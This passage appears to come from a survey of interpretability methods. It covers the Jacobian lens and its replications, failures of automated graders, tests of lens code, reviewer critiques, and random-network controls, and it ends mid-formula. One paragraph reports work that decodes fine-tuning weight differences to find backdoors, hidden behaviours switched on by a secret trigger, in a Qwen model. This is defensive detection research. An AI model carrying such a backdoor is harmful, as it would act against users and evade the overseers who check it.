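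Automated graders can fail in less obvious ways. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied features from a model that predicts protein structures in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five short stretches of protein, four in which a feature was active and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. To test the grader, they used 20 features that clearly responded to particular amino acids. Claude was right 17 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

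The script had limited the grader's output to 16 tokens, presumably too few to work through the examples and answer. With a limit of 512, the grader got 97 percent right. The prompt's wording mattered much less, with four versions scoring between 85 and 97 percent. Without the known-good features, Jedryszek and Crook would have had little way to tell whether the grader was broken or the features had no recognisable meaning.

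Passing this control doesn't show that the grader can recognise other kinds of feature, because all 20 controls were about amino-acid identity. Amino-acid identity turned out to be most of what the grader detected. Over 5,640 trials on other features, it was right 34.3 percent of the time, while a simple rule that used only the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3 percent. Of the 17 features that passed with the grader, 16 also passed with the rule. If a feature responds to an amino acid only where it binds zinc, for example, the grader could pass it from the amino acid alone. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing an odd one out with the same amino acids as the other four, which would force the grader to use the context.

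Another grader made errors when it was given too much context. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a lens for models that take images as well as text. The lens compares the vector for an image patch with stored vectors for words in nearly three million captions and returns the closest matches. GPT-5 then judges whether any of the top five fits the patch. When given the full captions, GPT-5 often found connections that weren't there, so the team gave it only the matched words. Its verdicts then agreed with human ones 84.4 percent of the time on 1,020 examples. The researchers made the human judgments themselves, so this is a weaker check than one with outside annotators.

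In the comparison with the logit lens, LatentLens can also join the pieces "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry" before the grader sees them, because it has the whole caption. The logit lens has only the pieces, so some of its failures may come from fragments that GPT-5 couldn't recognise, although that is unlikely to account for the whole gap of 68 to 24 percent.

### What each test can miss

The simplest check on lens code is to decode the model's final vector and compare the result with the model's own logits. In *JLence*, the two matched exactly on all four models. The check catches a missing or doubled normalisation and mishandled quirks such as Gemma-2's cap on its logits, $30\tanh(x/30)$, which changes the probabilities but not the order of the words. But it tests only the last layer, so it would miss a hook that is off by one layer everywhere else.

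Setting $J$ to the identity should return the logit lens, and both *JLence* and the GPT-2 replication passed this test with a difference of zero. The test shows that the code multiplies and decodes correctly. It doesn't check the fitted $J$, because the identity replaces it, so the test would pass even if the fitted matrix were all zeros.

A finite-difference check tests the derivative, and it would catch a transposed matrix or one full of zeros. However, it compares two calculations that use the same hook, positions and prompts. If the hook is in the wrong place, both give the derivative for the wrong layer, and they agree. They also agree if the code includes positions it should skip.

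Outliers can also hide errors from this check. Suppose the true product $Jv$ has one coordinate of 3,000 and 767 coordinates of about 1. If the code returned zero for all 767, the relative error of the whole vector would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{767}}{3000} \approx 0.9\%$$

A check that accepts errors of 2 percent would pass it, so on a model with massive activations one should also compare the coordinates separately.

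The averaging needs its own test, and the last layer provides one because the right answer there is known in advance. Take a sequence of $S$ positions and let the layer being read be the target layer itself. Nothing happens between the two, so a nudge at position $t$ changes the vector at $t$ by exactly the same amount and leaves every other position alone:

$$\frac{\partial h(t')}{\partial h(t)} = \begin{cases} I & \text{if } t' = t \\ 0 & \text{if } t' > t \end{cases}$$

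The J-lens formula averages over all pairs with $t \le t'$. There are $S(S+1)/2$ such pairs, and in $S$ of them the two positions are the same. The average is therefore

$$J = \frac{S \cdot I}{S(S+1)/2} = \frac{2}{S+1}\,I$$

For 128 positions, this puts 0.0155 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. *JLence* passed this test exactly.

Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* would give exactly $I$ instead, because it sums over the target positions before it averages over the source positions. The factor between the two versions, $(S+1)/2$ or 64.5 for 128 positions, doesn't affect the rankings, but the test is far less sensitive on Anthropic's version. Here are the values on the diagonal for the correct average and for four mistakes:

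| Pairs that enter the average, for 128 positions | Average over pairs | Sum over targets, then average over sources |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with $t \le t'$ (correct) | 0.0155 | 1 |
| Only $t' = t$ | 1 | 1 |
| First 16 source positions left out | 0.0177 | 1 |
| Last source position left out | 0.0154 | 1 |
| Earlier targets included as well | 0.0078 | 1 |

The pair average gives a different value for each mistake, while the other version gives 1 every time. It would pass even if the code dropped every later position, and with them everything the J-lens is supposed to capture about words further ahead. (Some of the mistakes may be deliberate settings, in which case the expected value changes. The last one is harmless for rankings, because the extra derivatives are all zero and only the divisor changes.)

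If the prompts differ in length, the pair average can also show whether the code averages within each prompt first or pools all the pairs. For one prompt of 9 positions and one of 99, averaging within each prompt first gives 0.11, while pooling gives 0.022. Anthropic's version gives 1 either way.

Even a test that uses the pair average can miss bugs. Every derivative at the last layer is either the identity or zero, so the test can't show how the average handles the enormous derivatives that may occur elsewhere. It would also miss a transposed matrix, because the identity is its own transpose. The test is informative only if the code computes the matrix rather than filling in the identity. *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*, a set of lenses for a Qwen model, fits blocks 0 to 34 and includes the identity as the matrix for block 35. That value is correct under Anthropic's convention, but it doesn't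 provide evidence about the other 35 matrices.

A more thorough test computes every derivative by brute force on a small example, averages them in a plain loop, and compares the result with the estimator's. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*, the source of the GPT-2 medium experiments, compares its estimator with PyTorch's full Jacobian on a toy model and reports a difference below $10^{-6}$. The Olmo author got a difference of $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ in a similar comparison, and also checked that no position affected an earlier one, which would mean that the code had mixed up its positions. People often split large fits across machines, so the merged result needs its own check. For *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, two machines each processed 125 prompts, and the merged matrix matched the weighted average of the halves to within $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

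None of these tests can detect a convention that the programmer has misunderstood, because the same misunderstanding goes into both sides of the comparison. Comparing the lens with someone else's can reveal such a mistake. After the four fixes, the Olmo author's code reproduced the published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.9984, and the sizes of the vectors agreed to within 0.2 percent. The sizes are worth checking even though they don't affect rankings. A factor of 64.5 wouldn't change the cosine similarity or the result of the swap test, where the pseudoinverse cancels it, but it would matter a great deal when steering a model by adding a fixed multiple of a J-lens direction.

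### What peer reviewers caught

Correct code can still compute the wrong quantity. "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. For example, the model should predict "Anna" after "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to". The paper attributed this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads and measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. If the circuit alone had nearly the same average as the full model, that counted as evidence that the circuit explained the behaviour.

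One of the paper's peer reviewers objected to averaging signed differences, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. An invented example makes the problem clear:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit alone | 7 | −1 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| Absolute gap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two averages match perfectly, yet the circuit prefers the wrong name on half the prompts. The absolute gap shows the mismatch.

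The signed average is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the model usually succeeds, since variation between prompts may then be noise that needs no explanation. But people also want circuits to help them predict failures, which makes the individual prompts matter. One of the paper's authors later found considerable variation with a stricter test, which replaced activations that shouldn't matter if the proposed circuit is right. The average difference fell to 1.85, half its original value, with a standard deviation of 2.13. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, the model preferred the wrong name on almost one prompt in five.

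Krojer and colleagues published an account of LatentLens's review at ICML 2026. One reviewer asked how they knew that the words LatentLens returned had any influence on the model's behaviour, and they replied that they didn't know. They had tried deleting either the interpretable or the uninterpretable image patches to see which mattered more for captions, but some models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to share. They argued that a hurried causal experiment at the end of a paper can do more harm than leaving the question to later work. That seems fair as long as the paper claims only that the vectors resemble those of certain words. The published version lists the missing causal evidence as a limitation.

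Reviewers also asked whether the results depended on the collection of captions. The team tested smaller random samples on three models and found that 67 percent of patches were interpretable with 1 percent of the stored vectors, compared with 72 percent with the full set. This is better evidence about the effect of the collection's size than of its content, because the samples contain the same kind of text as the full set.

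The submission had tested nine models that the team had trained and one publicly available model. In response to the request for more models, the final version added five. On two of these, only 33 to 35 percent of patches were interpretable. In November 2026, the team reported that this happened because a few stored vectors were the nearest match for most patches, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each coordinate by its own mean and standard deviation removed these "hubs". After rescaling, roughly 50 to 80 percent of patches were interpretable at every layer in the three models with the largest drops, including the publicly available model from the submission.

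The reviewers' request exposed more of the symptom, but the team found the cause on its own after publication. It had looked for outlier dimensions earlier and found no systematic evidence of them. Counting the distinct matches across the images would probably have revealed the hubs.

Reviewers can find many problems without the code. They needed only the papers to object to the signed average and the missing causal evidence. Published numbers can also point to a bug, as with the protein grader and the GPT-2 lens that scored below chance.

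Some errors can't be found without the code. The CCS paper describes a normalisation that scales each coordinate separately, but the released code scaled whole vectors. The code also normalised the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which lets information leak between them. The paper's first figure used training data. To notice such mismatches, a reader has to compare the paper and the code line by line.

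Someone else's fitted matrix revealed the wrong hook in the Olmo lenses. The code alone might not have, since it looks correct unless one knows which convention it was supposed to follow. Authors who can't release a model could still publish their fitted matrices where possible, along with the top ten words and the target's rank for every test prompt. With such a file from the GPT-2 replication, a reader could check within minutes whether the lens was returning the same list for every prompt.

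## Why replications of the same lens disagree

Two people can test the same lens with correct code and still get different results. The failed GPT-2 replication used the J-lens to recover the next few words of ordinary text, while Anthropic's main comparison used it to find concepts that appear nowhere in the text. Since July 2026, other people have run the J-lens on more than a dozen open models with different settings and scoring tasks, and much of the conflict between their results comes from the difference in tasks.

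### What the original tests scored

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew the hidden intermediate in advance and read the lens at one chosen token.

| Prompt set | What the model reads | Hidden intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | a two-step factual question | the fact that links the two steps |
| Multilingual | a question in another language | the English word for a concept in it |
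| Order of operations | an arithmetic expression | the result of the first operation |
| Poetry | the first line of a rhyming couplet | the rhyme word planned for the second line |
| Association | a passage that evokes an unnamed idea | the idea |
| Typo | a misspelled word | the correct spelling |

They plotted pass@k, the share of intermediates that reached the top $k$ at any layer, against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$, an intermediate whose best rank is $r$ contributes

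$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

to the average, or zero if $r$ is above $K$. With $K = 100$, rank 1 earns 1 point, rank 10 earns half a point and rank 100 earns nothing. The score therefore measures whether someone reading a short list would see the word. An improvement from rank 8,000 to rank 400, like the one in the GPT-2 replication, would not change it.

The J-lens led the logit lens by a modest margin on the multihop and association sets and by a large margin on the other four. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), which tests a rival method on the same material, reports that the released sets contain 92 multihop prompts and 102 association passages. With about 100 prompts, a hit rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Comparing two lenses on the same prompts is more precise, but a modest lead could easily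 disappear when someone repeats the test on another model.

The team found almost nothing with the tuned lens on the association and poetry sets, where they read it at a full stop and at a line break. The likely next token at those positions has little to do with the idea or the rhyme. On next-token prediction the order reversed, with the tuned lens best and the J-lens worst. So the choice of task can put either lens first on the same model.

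The way a score combines layers also affects the comparison. The logit lens often finds an intermediate late in the network, and an any-layer score gives it full credit for that. Nanda suspects that this hides part of the J-lens's practical advantage, which is in earlier layers. The R-lens team averages over layers instead, which favors early detection.

Combining layers can also worsen the J-lens's results. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They compared the weights of Qwen3.5-4B before and after fine-tuning and decoded the main directions of the difference into words. The J-lens gave the backdoor's word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. When they combined all the layers into one ranking, the J-lens rarely helped, because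 it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++ lens, which filters out noisy derivatives, improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings.

### Variants with one target position

Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a self-only version of the J-lens, which keeps only a nudge's effect at its own position, and a future-only version, which keeps only its effects at later positions. In other variants, they held attention patterns fixed while taking derivatives, used the final layer as the target instead of the penultimate one, or replaced the mean with a median.

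The reported results were fairly consistent across these choices. The mean with the penultimate layer was slightly better at finding intermediates, and fixing the attention patterns could increase the effect of removing a direction. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout, perhaps because that layer mainly calibrates the next-token prediction.

Nanda draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. He reads them as showing that the single-position variants beat the logit lens only mildly, so later positions account for most of the J-lens's lead. The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose, with invented scores, that the logit lens scored 0.50, the self-only lens 0.52 and the full J-lens 0.58. The two versions of the J-lens would look similar, but the self-only version would keep only a quarter of the full version's lead over the logit lens. Nanda adds that,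 according to the authors, even a single-position J-lens gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers, an advantage that an any-layer score would mostly miss.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* tried to separate the two parts more directly, by either removing the same-position derivatives or keeping only those. One version was expected to be good at words that come soon and the other at lasting concepts, but the two abilities tended to improve or worsen together. The work is unfinished, but this result is a reason to doubt that the matrix divides neatly into a next-word part and a concept part.

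### Qwen 3.6 27B: a partial replication

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia came closest to a full replication, using Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions, where the activations were unusually large. They also had to write new test questions, because many of the original ones didn't suit the model's abilities.

The typo test replicated, and so did the multilingual test, both for reading the concept and for changing the answer with a swap. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. The association test scored poorly, but Nanda counts it as a success because the dataset accepted only one correct word per passage. When the team checked by hand, related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. Nanda may well be right, but a judgement made after seeing the scores is weaker evidence than a list of acceptable words written beforehand.

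In the multihop experiment, swapping the hidden intermediate changed the answer, as in the original paper. But the team also tried swapping the answer directly, for example "Paris" for "Beijing" instead of "France" for "China", and this worked better throughout.

If the model first identifies France and then uses it to get Paris, there should be layers where it represents the country but not yet the city. Swapping the country at those layers should change the answer, and swapping the city should have little effect. If swapping the city changes the answer more at every layer, the country swap may work only because the direction for "France" overlaps with the one for "Paris".

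A small example shows how. Suppose the activation contains 10 units of "Paris" and no separate "France" at all. Let the "France" direction have cosine similarity $c$ with "Paris", let "China" have the same similarity with "Beijing", and let all other pairs be perpendicular. The lens then reads $10c$ units of "France" and none of "China". After the country swap, the activation contains

$$10(1 - c^2) \text{ units of Paris} \quad\text{and}\quad 10c^2 \text{ units of Beijing}$$

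With $c = 0.5$, that is 7.5 and 2.5. The swap raises "Beijing" even though the model never used the country. Swapping the cities directly gives 0 and 10, so it always does at least as well.

How much the overlap matters depends on the scoring. Nanda's team measured how much the new answer's probability changed, and even a small overlap can raise that probability. Gurnee and colleagues counted a swap as a success only when the new answer came first, which in this example requires $c$ above 0.71. Their swaps of the intermediate also took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, which overlap alone doesn't explain.

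The result weakens the multihop claim for this dataset, but not for every model. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Better questions would have answers that don't resemble the intermediate, as when the intermediate is "spider" and the answer is its number of legs.

### Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2: two tasks, two winners

*JLence*, written from scratch without Anthropic's code, tests two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models. Its main example is a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. The table gives the rank of "Paris" in the whole vocabulary, where 0 is best.

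| Model | J-lens | Logit lens in the middle layers | Layer where the logit lens recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | about 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | about 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | about 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | 31 |

On all four models, the J-lens finds "Paris" well before the logit lens does. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it also ranks "France" first at layer 6, just before "Paris" appears.

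*JLence* also measures how often each lens's top word matches the model's own next token. By this measure, the logit lens ties or beats the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first test favors the J-lens on the same model, so two replications that each ran only one of the tests would disagree about whether the J-lens is worth using.

This difference must come from the choice of prompt and the metric. It can't be a difference between hidden intermediates and next tokens, because "Paris" is the next token in the Eiffel Tower prompt. That prompt needs a fact the model has to look up, whereas much ordinary text continues with words like "of". A rank of 2 to 4 means "Paris" is third to fifth on the list. If only the top word counts, that is a miss, and so is the logit lens's rank of 7,962. A single prompt is also weak evidence, particularly one that a model can answer by association.

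The J-lens can beat the logit lens at next-token prediction, as it did on the larger models. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top word matched the model's next token 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. At layers 19 to 26 of Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens matched 11 to 14 percent of the time and the logit lens 6 to 8 percent, and the logit lens overtook it only near the end. The result on Claude was the opposite, but the gap reported there was in KL divergence, which depends on the whole distribution and not just the top word.

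### A swap that spread to Germany, and a failed selectivity test

The interventions in *JLence* had less consistent results. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, as the workspace idea predicts. If the swap is specific to France, it should not change the answers about Germany. It didn't on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and the chat version of Gemma-2-9B switched from "Berlin" to "Beijing" with a probability of 0.72. On those two models, the "France" direction probably includes something like "European country", so the swap isn't specific to France.

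The clearest failure concerned selectivity, the claim that a model needs its workspace for multi-step reasoning but not for more automatic tasks. The test removed 40 J-lens directions from layers 15 to 32 of the same Gemma model and, for comparison, 40 random directions.

| Directions removed | Change in multi-step reasoning | Change in automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | −35.6% | −17.4% |
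| Random | −31.8% | −42.9% |

Removing the J-lens directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic abilities, but removing random directions did almost as much damage to reasoning. The loss in reasoning therefore gives little reason to think that the J-lens directions are special. *JLence* concludes that the claim that removing them selectively hurts reasoning did not replicate.

That verdict is fair, but the results aren't wholly negative. The J-lens removal spared automatic abilities far more than the random removal did, as the workspace claim would predict, though it could also just have been the gentler removal on those tasks. *JLence* doesn't report the number of questions or a margin of error for these percentages, so even the direction of the 3.8-point difference in reasoning is uncertain.

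The replication also removed the same 40 J-lens directions every time, while Anthropic's method picks out a small set of active directions for each input. *JLence* tried a per-input version on the Qwen models, and reasoning survived or improved, partly because the removal stopped the models from writing blanks in place of answers, as on an exam paper. In another test, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made Gemma continue a Spanish story in French, whereas Claude had continued in Spanish.

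*JLence* suggests that scale explains the disagreement, because models of up to 9 billion parameters use these directions for nearly everything. That's plausible, but the simpler selection method could also be responsible. Running Anthropic's per-input procedure on a much larger open model would help separate the two explanations.

### Five small models and the released code

An independent researcher used Anthropic's released estimator, unchanged, to test whether small models have a workspace. The researcher fitted a lens on the same 100 documents for each of five models and set the success thresholds in advance. The swap test used only the two-step questions that a model had answered correctly.

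| Model | Questions answered correctly | Intermediate readable | Swap gives the new answer | New answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 90 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 15 of 90 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 of 90 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 of 90 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37 of 90 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 | 27 of 37 |

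Swaps failed in all 22 attempts on the two GPT-2 models and worked 38 to 49 percent of the time on the Qwen3 models. The samples are small. The 38 percent figure comes from three successes in eight attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 69 percent. The true rate on GPT-2 could be as high as about 13 percent. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. If swaps worked on GPT-2 38 percent of the time, the probability of 22 independent attempts all failing would be below 1 in 10,000. The attempts aren't quite independent, because the two GPT-2 models probably answered some of the same questions.

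Overall ability doesn't explain the gap very well either. Qwen3-0.6B answered about as few questions as GPT-2 small, but its swaps worked three times out of eight. The researcher credits modern pretraining but acknowledges that the data, the architecture and the tokenizer all changed between 2019 and 2025. The base model's result shows that swaps can work without instruction tuning, but 49 and 39 percent are too close, with samples this size, to show that base models are better.

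The lens could read the intermediate in 13 of the 22 GPT-2 cases, but swapping it never changed the answer. GPT-2 may have reached its few correct answers by association, or by guessing a common city, in which case no swap of the intermediate could have changed the answer. The study reports no baseline for how often an unrelated intermediate would have counted as readable, and no scores for the logit lens, so it doesn't show which lens reads GPT-2 better.

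A second measure, the share of activation variance along the lens's top directions, was at chance for GPT-2 and about twice chance for Qwen3. Delisle and Tan found 97 percent of GPT-2's variance along a single direction, so this measure may mostly reflect how the lens treats that direction. This makes the result weaker support than it would be if the variance were spread more evenly.

### Different operations called a swap

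In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the J-lens to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. They followed Anthropic's method closely, with 1,000 prompts and the same six test sets, and used next-token agreement only as a supplementary check.

They noticed that published swaps don't all use the same operation. Let $a$ and $b$ be unit vectors for the old and new concepts. One version moves the old concept's component over to the new one:

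$$h' = h + (h \cdot a)(b - a)$$

If $h \cdot a$ is −3, this adds three units of the old concept and subtracts three of the new one, which is the opposite of the intended change. Wang and Reid avoid that by using the absolute value $|h \cdot a|$. Anthropic's formula exchanges the amounts of the two concepts, so if the activation already contains 5 units of the new concept and 2 of the old, the exchange weakens the new concept from 5 units to 2.

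When the task was to make the model name the new concept, the sign-guarded version put that concept in the top five more often than the exchange did, in all five models tested with both. On two-step questions, however, it often made the model output the new intermediate instead of the answer. For instance, after a swap from Brazil to Mexico in a question about language, the correct new answer is "Spanish", but a model might output "Mexico". An edit that strong could count as a success or a failure depending on which word the script checks.

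The tokenizer can also change the test. The original intermediates were all single tokens, but a word that is one token for Claude may be several for another model. On a separate set of 126 questions, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens got much worse as the intermediate grew longer. Wang and Reid therefore scored only words that were single tokens in each model's vocabulary and reported how many remained. A replication that scores the first fragment of a longer word is a different test.

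Their results also suggest that some of the six sets are harder than others. On Mamba-2, the ordinary J-lens scored 0.475 on multihop questions but 0.058 on association. A J-lens fitted to the recurrent state scored 0.237 on association but only 0.101 on poetry, which was 0.052 above a control with the state's coordinates scrambled. Nanda's team also had trouble with association and poetry on a very different model. Someone who tested only those two sets would judge the lens much less favorably.

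### The replications side by side

| Model | Code | Prompts for fitting | Positions skipped | Scoring task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 1,000 | none | hidden intermediates | J-lens ahead on 6 of 6 sets |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's | 1,000 | none | next token | J-lens behind through most of the network |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | new | 25 | first 4 | hidden intermediates and swaps | multilingual and typo replicated, multihop ambiguous, poetry and arithmetic failed |
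| Qwen2.5-1.5B | new | small samples | apparently none | rank of "Paris" on one prompt | J-lens far ahead in the middle layers |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | new | small samples | apparently none | next token | logit lens level or ahead in the middle layers |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | new | small samples | apparently none | next token | J-lens ahead in the middle layers |
| GPT-2 small and medium | Anthropic's | 100 | first 16 (the default) | swaps of the intermediate | 0 of 22 worked |
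| Three Qwen3 models | Anthropic's | 100 | first 16 (the default) | swaps of the intermediate | 32 of 73 worked |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | new, same recipe | 1,000 | first 16 and last | hidden intermediates | J-lens on the recurrent state ahead of the ordinary J-lens on 6 of 6 sets |
| Qwen3.5-4B | new, same recipe | 300 | first 16 | words naming a backdoor | J-lens better within layers, rarely better overall |
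| GPT-2 small | new | 30 or 150 | 0, 16 or 32 | next token, and tokens up to five positions ahead | logit lens ahead at all 11 layers on the next token, and at all five distances |

Neither the number of prompts nor the number of skipped positions separates the successful replications from the failed ones, although the latter made a large difference within GPT-2. The scoring task and the age of the model separate them better, but the effects of these two factors are hard to tell apart because *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared lenses without testing intermediates, and the one study that swapped intermediates on GPT-2 didn't compare lenses.

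### What the other models suggest about GPT-2

Size alone now looks like a poor explanation for the GPT-2 failure. Qwen3-0.6B is less than twice as large as GPT-2 medium, yet some of its swaps worked. Something more specific to GPT-2 is probably involved, such as its training data, its outliers or an unusually good logit lens.

The averaging over later positions offers another explanation, which would make next-token recovery the wrong test. Under idealised conditions, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* shows what the average Jacobian predicts. Let $y$ be the average of the final-layer vectors at the current position and all later ones. If the activations $h$ follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, then

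$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$. The J-lens would then be predicting an average over the rest of the passage, and the vector that determines the next token is only one term in that average. (Under the same conditions, Nanda's distinction between a derivative and a regression would disappear. Real activations with huge outliers are far from Gaussian, and GPT-2's especially so.)

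*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that averaging over positions favours features whose effects persist. Suppose one feature raises the score of "basketball" by 0.3 at each of ten positions, for a total of 3, and another raises "of" by 2 at the current position but has later effects that cancel out. The lens will weight "basketball" more heavily, even though "of" is the better guess for the next token.

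How much do the later positions contribute? Elie, in *J-space, open models*, measured this on six open models, in experiments that an AI agent largely designed and ran. At most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reached the next position. In a middle layer of one Qwen model, the effect then shrank to 26 percent of its size between 12 and 96 tokens away, which fits a decay of $\Delta^{-0.65}$ with distance $\Delta$. Assuming that decay from the start, and the full quarter at distance one, the later effects in a 128-token sequence add up to

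$$0.25\sum_{\Delta=1}^{127}\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{128}\right)\Delta^{-0.65} \approx 2.3$$

times the immediate effect if they all point the same way. The factor in brackets allows for there being fewer pairs of positions at longer distances. If the effects point in unrelated directions, the total is only about 0.4 times the immediate effect. So for a persistent concept, the later positions can outweigh the current one, and for a fleeting one they mostly add noise.

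Averaging may have caused the GPT-2 failure, but this is an inference, and some evidence goes against it. The J-lens averages over later positions on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B too, yet it beat the logit lens at matching the next token in their middle layers. On GPT-2, it also lost to the logit lens on tokens two to five positions ahead, where averaging should hurt less. At most, averaging probably explains why the J-lens had no advantage on GPT-2, but it can't easily explain why the lens's ranks there were worse than chance.

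In the study that used Anthropic's own estimator, the lens apparently recovered more than half of the intermediates, which makes it somewhat more plausible that the GPT-2 replication has a coding error. But the two studies used different prompts and different scores, so a bug is only one possible explanation.

Someone could test these explanations by comparing four lenses on GPT-2: the logit lens and the full, self-only and future-only J-lenses, with all three J-lenses fitted on the same text using Anthropic's code. They would score each lens on how well it recovers both next tokens and hidden intermediates. If averaging is the cause, the self-only lens should recover next tokens much better than the full J-lens. If the self-only lens does just as badly, GPT-2's outliers or the linear approximation itself is more likely the cause. If the full J-lens does far better than it did in the failed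 replication, the replication's code is the first thing to check.

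## Control comparisons for lenses, features and circuits

A control runs the same procedure where the claimed structure is absent, to see whether the result is similar. For example, the J-lens could read 13 hidden intermediates on GPT-2, but that count would be meaningless if unrelated words had counted as readable just as often.

### What each control rules out

A control removes the claimed structure but keeps some other possible cause of the result. If the result disappears, the other cause can't have produced it alone.

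| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The text and the architecture give this result without any training |
| Random layers on top of trained embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for its input tokens) | The information is already in the vectors for single tokens |
| Shuffled labels | The analysis can fit any labels at all |
| A random direction of equal size | Any disturbance this large would change the answer |
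| Repeated extraction | The difference is ordinary variation between runs |
| A classifier that sees only the text | The words give the answer away, and the activations add nothing |

For a lens's rank scores, a constant ranking does a similar job.

Shuffled-label controls matter most when there are few examples. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) with 768 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 300 sentences perfectly, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the label. If the probe also beats chance on held-out sentences with shuffled labels, the analysis is flawed. For example, the researcher may have used the test data to choose the best layer.

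A random direction is an "equal size" control only if removing it changes the activation as much as removing the lens direction does. In GPT-2 small, a random direction accounts on average for 1/768 of an activation's squared length. A lens direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the activation accounts for 9 percent, about 69 times as much. Removing the lens direction therefore moves the activation about eight times as far, and might do more damage for that reason alone. A random control can still be decisive, as in the Gemma-2 test in *JLence*, where removing random directions hurt reasoning almost as much as removing J-lens directions.

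Researchers also have to search the control as widely as they searched the model under study. If they test 24 layers at the 5 percent level and report the best one, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or about 71 percent, assuming the tests are independent. Comparing that best layer with a single layer of one random network would make a chance result look like a real effect.

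### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. It collects cases where a method gave a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. Attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a prediction, can look as sensible for a randomised network as for the original. Probes recover information from randomised embeddings with high accuracy, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find seemingly interpretable features in random transformers.

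Causal methods can also find explanations in random networks. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the network was random. Causal abstraction looks for a high-level algorithm inside a network by swapping activations. One proof shows that existing versions of the method can, in general, find an algorithm in a random network.

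The paper's own small example uses a randomly initialised BERT. Across 300 film-review sentences, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. The paper acknowledges that a correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Cases are harder when an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a random network.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest average error,

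$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\text{model}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures how far that answer is from the model's. If several incompatible explanations tie, researchers should report all of them instead of whichever one their method happened to return.

They would also test the result against a stated alternative, such as random weights. If $T$ is the score on the real model and $T_b$ the score on the $b$-th of $B$ randomised models, the p-value is

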